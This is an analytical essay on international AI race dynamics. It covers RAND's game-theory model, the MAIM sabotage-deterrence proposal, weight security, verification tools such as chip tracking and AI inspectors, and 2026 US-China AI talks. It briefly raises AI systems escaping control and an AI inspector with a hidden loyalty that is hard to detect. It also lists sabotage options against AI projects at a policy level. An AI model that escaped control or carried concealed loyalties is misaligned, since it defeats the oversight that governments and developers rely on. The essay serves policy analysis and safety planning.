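All these checks depend on outsiders being able to see inside the project. *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter from early December 2026, reports that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within the company. Amodei has also published a five-part plan for AI legislation. Voluntary access is a useful start, but a company can withdraw it when the evaluators find something embarrassing. A legal right for evaluators to stay, see every internal model and report directly to a court or legislature would be much harder to take away.

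## How rival states would respond to a guarded lead

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can race to overtake it, steal its work, sabotage it or negotiate. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when two countries would race and when they could both hold back.

### RAND's model of the race

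In the model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Neither knows what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them builds AGI. Four numbers determine the results:

- A: the value of AGI to the country that builds it first
- B: its value to the other country
- c: the harm both suffer if either one accelerates, for example from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers
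- x: the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates, which is below 50%

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x. The higher chance adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, and accelerating subtracts c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 24, because it raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the winner gets 80 more than the loser. The table gives the expected payoffs for a small danger (c = 10) and a large one (c = 40), with country 1's payoff first.

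| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74, 26 | 44, −4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26, 74 | −4, 44 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

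When c is 40, a country does better by holding back if its rival does the same (60 against 44), but it should still race if its rival races (20 against −4). Game theorists call this a coordination game. It is stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Here, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so (24 ÷ 40). If c were 240, the threshold would be 10%.

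In the model, it is never safe for a country to hold back against a rival that is racing. That result depends on the questionable assumption that both countries suffer the full harm even if the careful one builds AGI first. If the harm came only from an AGI built at the accelerated pace, neither country would be harmed if the careful one won. In the example, holding back would then be the better choice even against a racing rival once c exceeded 120.

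Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two governments agree about the danger and control their companies. If one government thought c was 10 and the other thought it was 40, the first would be less worried and would race regardless, and the second would race too if it knew this.

### When the countries can watch each other

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. That threat can make restraint stable even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

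Suppose c is 10, the chance of AGI arriving is 10% in each round, and the countries earn the same from their existing AI at either pace. A country that cheats gets a head start of one round, which is worth 2.4 (10% of 24). But it also starts a dangerous race that lowers its payoff by 10, so it loses overall. If the chance of AGI were 50% in each round, the head start would be worth 12 and the country would gain by cheating. An agreement to hold back could therefore fail just as AGI became likely to arrive soon.

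The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating. If a country could accelerate in secret for six rounds, with a 10% chance of AGI in each, there would be a 47% chance of AGI arriving while its rival was still holding back. The head start would be worth about 11, which outweighs the danger, so inspectors would have to discover the cheating within five rounds.

### How security changes the incentive to race

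Better security can make a race more likely because it makes being first more important. If weights are easy to steal, the loser will soon have a copy of the winner's AGI, which reduces both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing.

The effect can be large enough to change which game the countries are playing. Suppose that theft would leave both countries with 60, instead of one with 100 and the other with 20, and that c is 10. If the chance of theft is 80%, accelerating alone is worth only 4.8, which is less than c, so the countries can coordinate. If better security cuts the chance to 20%, accelerating alone is worth 19.2, which is more than c, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Security also lowers c by keeping weights away from terrorists, which makes a race less harmful but gives each country even less reason to avoid one.

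Once a country is ahead, better security can let it slow down. A developer with a secure four-month lead could spend three months checking its system and still be first. If a rival with as much hardware stole its automated researcher, the lead would disappear and both sides would have to hurry. Even the expectation of a theft might make the leader rush to use its advantage before losing it.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on timing. Before anyone has a clear lead, security mainly makes winning more valuable. After that, it mainly protects the time a leader could use for safety. That time helps only if the leader is willing to use it for safety, and Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to give up only a third of its lead.

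The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so even if they kept out Chinese spies, none of them could pause for three months without losing first place to another. Better security would make a slowdown more likely only if the government made all of them slow down or they agreed to do it together.

The risk that securing weights would encourage a race is, on balance, a poor reason to leave them exposed. Governments already believe that being first matters, and a theft just before AI research became automated could remove the only period in which anyone would have time to be careful. But the risk does mean that security works better alongside an agreement with rivals than as a substitute for one.

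### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, expect rivals to attack a project that threatens to dominate them. They argue that a state would feel threatened whether its rival kept control of a superintelligence or lost control of it, and so would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

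"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if every government knows its rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none should attempt one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other. A state attacking a rival's project could choose from increasingly serious measures.

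| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages, breaking into employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

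Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In their historical examples, states sometimes sabotage a threatening project and sometimes accept it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China went on to build its weapons.

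### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project

A very large AI project would be hard to hide from rival states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that one unknown flaw in the Slack messaging service or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

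Rival states would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or run automated researchers. Suppose there are 20 large projects, one of them dangerous. If spies have a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 5% chance of misjudging each of the others, any given alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true.

Strong security would make such mistakes more likely. The draft SL5 standard is meant to stop the kinds of spying MAIM relies on. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for a national project, because rivals may keep pace by stealing its work if they can spy on it and may attack it if they can't.

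Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their weights from terrorists. Security at about SL3 could satisfy both aims, since it should stop criminals but not leading states. But the leader would have to leave its model open to theft by rival intelligence services, which no government is likely to do willingly.

### Whether sabotage would work

Attackers have some advantages. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not notice sabotage. Data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

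Cost is now a weaker obstacle than it seemed in 2025, because Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. But a project that spent several extra years digging could still lose its lead before it opened.

Sabotage would usually delay a project rather than end it. A developer can restart training from a saved copy, unless the attacker has secretly corrupted that too. Delaying a developer with a four-month lead by three months could be very useful to a rival, but the rival might have to attack again a few months later. If each attack had a 5% chance of starting a war, five attacks would have a 23% chance of starting one.

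Sabotage would also become harder once the system existed. The developer could keep copies of the weights at several sites, and an advanced AI might help find intruders. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when they knew least about whether the project was dangerous.

Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a developer that blames faulty chips does not learn that a rival is willing to attack. If the developer discovers the sabotage, it can fix the vulnerability the rival exploited and may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a state that revealed exactly how it would attack would help its rival prepare.

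### Where the red line lies and how threats escalate

Deterrence works only if both sides recognise the same line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, but automation is arriving gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, while people still direct the research. A rival could reasonably draw the line before, at or after this stage.

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check but could miss the most capable model. Under such a limit, Grok 4 would have counted as more dangerous than GPT-5, which scored higher after a much smaller training run.

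Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep a crisis under control. Governments would agree on what each kind of attack means, improve their cyberattacks so they would not need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. They would also agree not to fortify those centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help them avoid attacking ordinary AI services.

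These measures reduce the danger but do not make MAIM as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival finishes, so waiting can be the riskier choice. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might also expect a limited attack to stay limited. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would expect a milder response.

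The threats may not be mutual either. Russia has nuclear weapons that a superintelligence might neutralise, but it is not one of the two leading AI powers, so it could sabotage an American project without risking a comparable one of its own. To deter this, the United States would have to threaten something other than Russian AI, which would move the conflict beyond data centres.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning against openly seeking dominance than as a plan for keeping the peace. Under MAIM, a leader has good reason to expect interference, but neither side can be sure when it would come or how far it would go.

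### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. Advocates assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a country that races has to survive three dangers:

- **War.** Rivals who expect to lose their nuclear deterrent may attack before the project succeeds.
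- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to make the system safe. Any system able to defeat the world's armies would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control.
- **Concentrated power at home.** The few people controlling the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country, too. Developing it quickly and in secret would leave the public little say.

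A government might race to build superintelligence even if it could lose control of it. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it should build the system. But if racing also brings a 10% risk of war and a 5% risk of a domestic takeover, the combined risk of racing is about 23% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), which makes holding back safer at 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would favour restraint even without those extra risks.

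Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. In RAND's example with a c of 40, the threshold was 60%. The disagreement between "trust dilemma" and "prisoner's dilemma" is therefore mostly about how dangerous racing is, which nobody can measure yet.

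The argument works best against people who claim that superintelligence would bring sudden military dominance. People who expect a smaller economic advantage can avoid its conclusion, but they also have less reason to race. The claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI is weaker, because in 2026 the same companies use the same kinds of chips, and often the same models, for customers and for research.

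### The case for democracies winning

Those who want democracies to build superintelligence first fear that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent and impose it on others. They think democracies would at least begin with courts, elections and a free press. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide wars, and Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI. In 2024, a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

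The argument is strongest if China would race whatever the United States did, because American restraint might then let China win. The RAND model can represent this fear if B, the value of losing, is set very low. If losing to an authoritarian rival were worth −100 instead of 20, accelerating alone would be worth 60, and even a c of 40 would not stop a race. RAND's own version requires B to be positive, so it leaves out the possibility that losing would be worse than a world without AGI.

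China's leaders could make the same calculation about an American victory. The more openly Washington promises dominance, the more Beijing has to fear from losing, and the more reason it has to race or resort to sabotage. Winning would preserve democracy only if the winner's institutions could control the system. Katzke and Futerman doubt that they could if the project were secret and hurried.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American bid for monopoly. They expect China to interfere with a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which it could see by satellite. They have no more faith in a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it. They think a treaty without verification would fail. Katzke and Futerman agree, but are more optimistic that verification can work.

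A democratic government can try to stay ahead without seeking dominance. It could keep several developers in business, protect their weights and offer China mutual inspections. That would give up the sudden victory Aschenbrenner has in mind but give rivals less reason to attack.

### Shared and verified programmes

Countries could build advanced AI in one international project, or keep separate projects and verify that each follows agreed limits. The first option resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946 for nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, and others have suggested an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

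Sharing the benefits would weaken the incentive to race. In the RAND example, the two countries receive 120 in total before subtracting the danger. If they divided it 75 to 45 instead of 100 to 20, accelerating alone would be worth 9, which is below a c of 10, so both could hold back. But a promise to share would be hard to enforce against a country that had gained a decisive advantage, so the partners would need physical control from the start. For example, they could keep the weights at a jointly guarded site that no member could run alone.

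A joint international project would be very hard to secure. Staff from every member country would need access, and some might work for their countries' intelligence services. The project could not restrict its most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country. A shared monopoly would also need checks on its leaders, because no competing project could restrain them.

Separate projects would avoid some of these problems but depend on inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several tools that could work together:

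- A register could record who owns advanced chips and every resale or move.
- Cameras that reveal tampering could show that the chips were still in their declared data centre.
- Chips could estimate their location from the time signals take to reach known landmarks, with an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres.
- An AI inspector could examine code inside a data centre and report only whether it broke the rules.
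- Joint off-switches could let the parties stop a dangerous project together.

A human inspector might learn valuable methods while checking a site, so using an AI inspector instead could ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues call this tool speculative. Both countries would have to trust that neither had secretly changed the inspector, and a hidden loyalty in an AI model is hard to detect.

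Tracking chips is more practical, and it could show when a country was assembling an unusually large project, though not when a developer had found a much more efficient training method. A first agreement could use chip records to limit the largest projects, then add inspections of what the chips were running as inspection methods improved.

### What the United States and China have done

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks while continuing to compete for the lead. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence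 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese presidents would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries.

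Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's government objected and threatened countermeasures. It has some leverage because the United States buys critical minerals from China. China's suspension of export bans on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

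Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Both sides promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition between the countries. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump on that competition: "whoever wins SI wins."

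None of these publicly described steps limits how fast either country can develop AI or lets either inspect the other's projects. In RAND's terms, they hardly change the value of winning or the ability to detect cheating. A rule about human involvement in military operations would not cover an automated researcher at a company.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If a Chinese training run failed and engineers suspected American sabotage, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask the United States about it before deciding whether to retaliate. They might not believe the answer, but repeated use during smaller incidents could build some trust. Shared testing methods could also help the two governments reach a similar view of the danger, which RAND's model suggests they need before they can coordinate.

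The effect of the chip limits is less certain. They may protect an American lead by keeping China from running as many automated researchers as the United States. But they also give China more reason to develop its own chips and to doubt that Washington wants an equal agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

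Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written version of the military agreement, or a list of the incidents each side must report, would be a small but verifiable step forward.

### What smaller states could do

Most countries cannot afford to race for AGI, but they can benefit from following. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might gain from a leader's work, perhaps more than the leader does. A smaller state could run open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, and concentrate on using them well in its hospitals, schools and industries. That strategy would become riskier if leaders kept their automated researchers to themselves or stopped selling access.

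Countries that supply something essential have more influence. Taiwan is central to making AI chips, so no leading project can ignore it, but that importance could also make it a target in a conflict between larger powers. A supplier would be safer if it coordinated with others, because a superpower could punish one country more easily than a group it depended on.

States that host data centres have less control than they may seem to. The new American rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so the rule gives these countries a reason to let American companies run their data centres. Under MAIM, hosting a foreign project could also expose them to sabotage. Before approving such a project, a host could demand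 the right to inspect it and shut it down.

Smaller states could also help with verification. The United States and China might each reject inspectors from the other but accept a team from countries that neither controls. Those countries could start training inspectors and testing chip-tracking equipment in their own data centres before the larger powers agree to use either. Offering a working system would give them more influence over the terms than waiting for an invitation.
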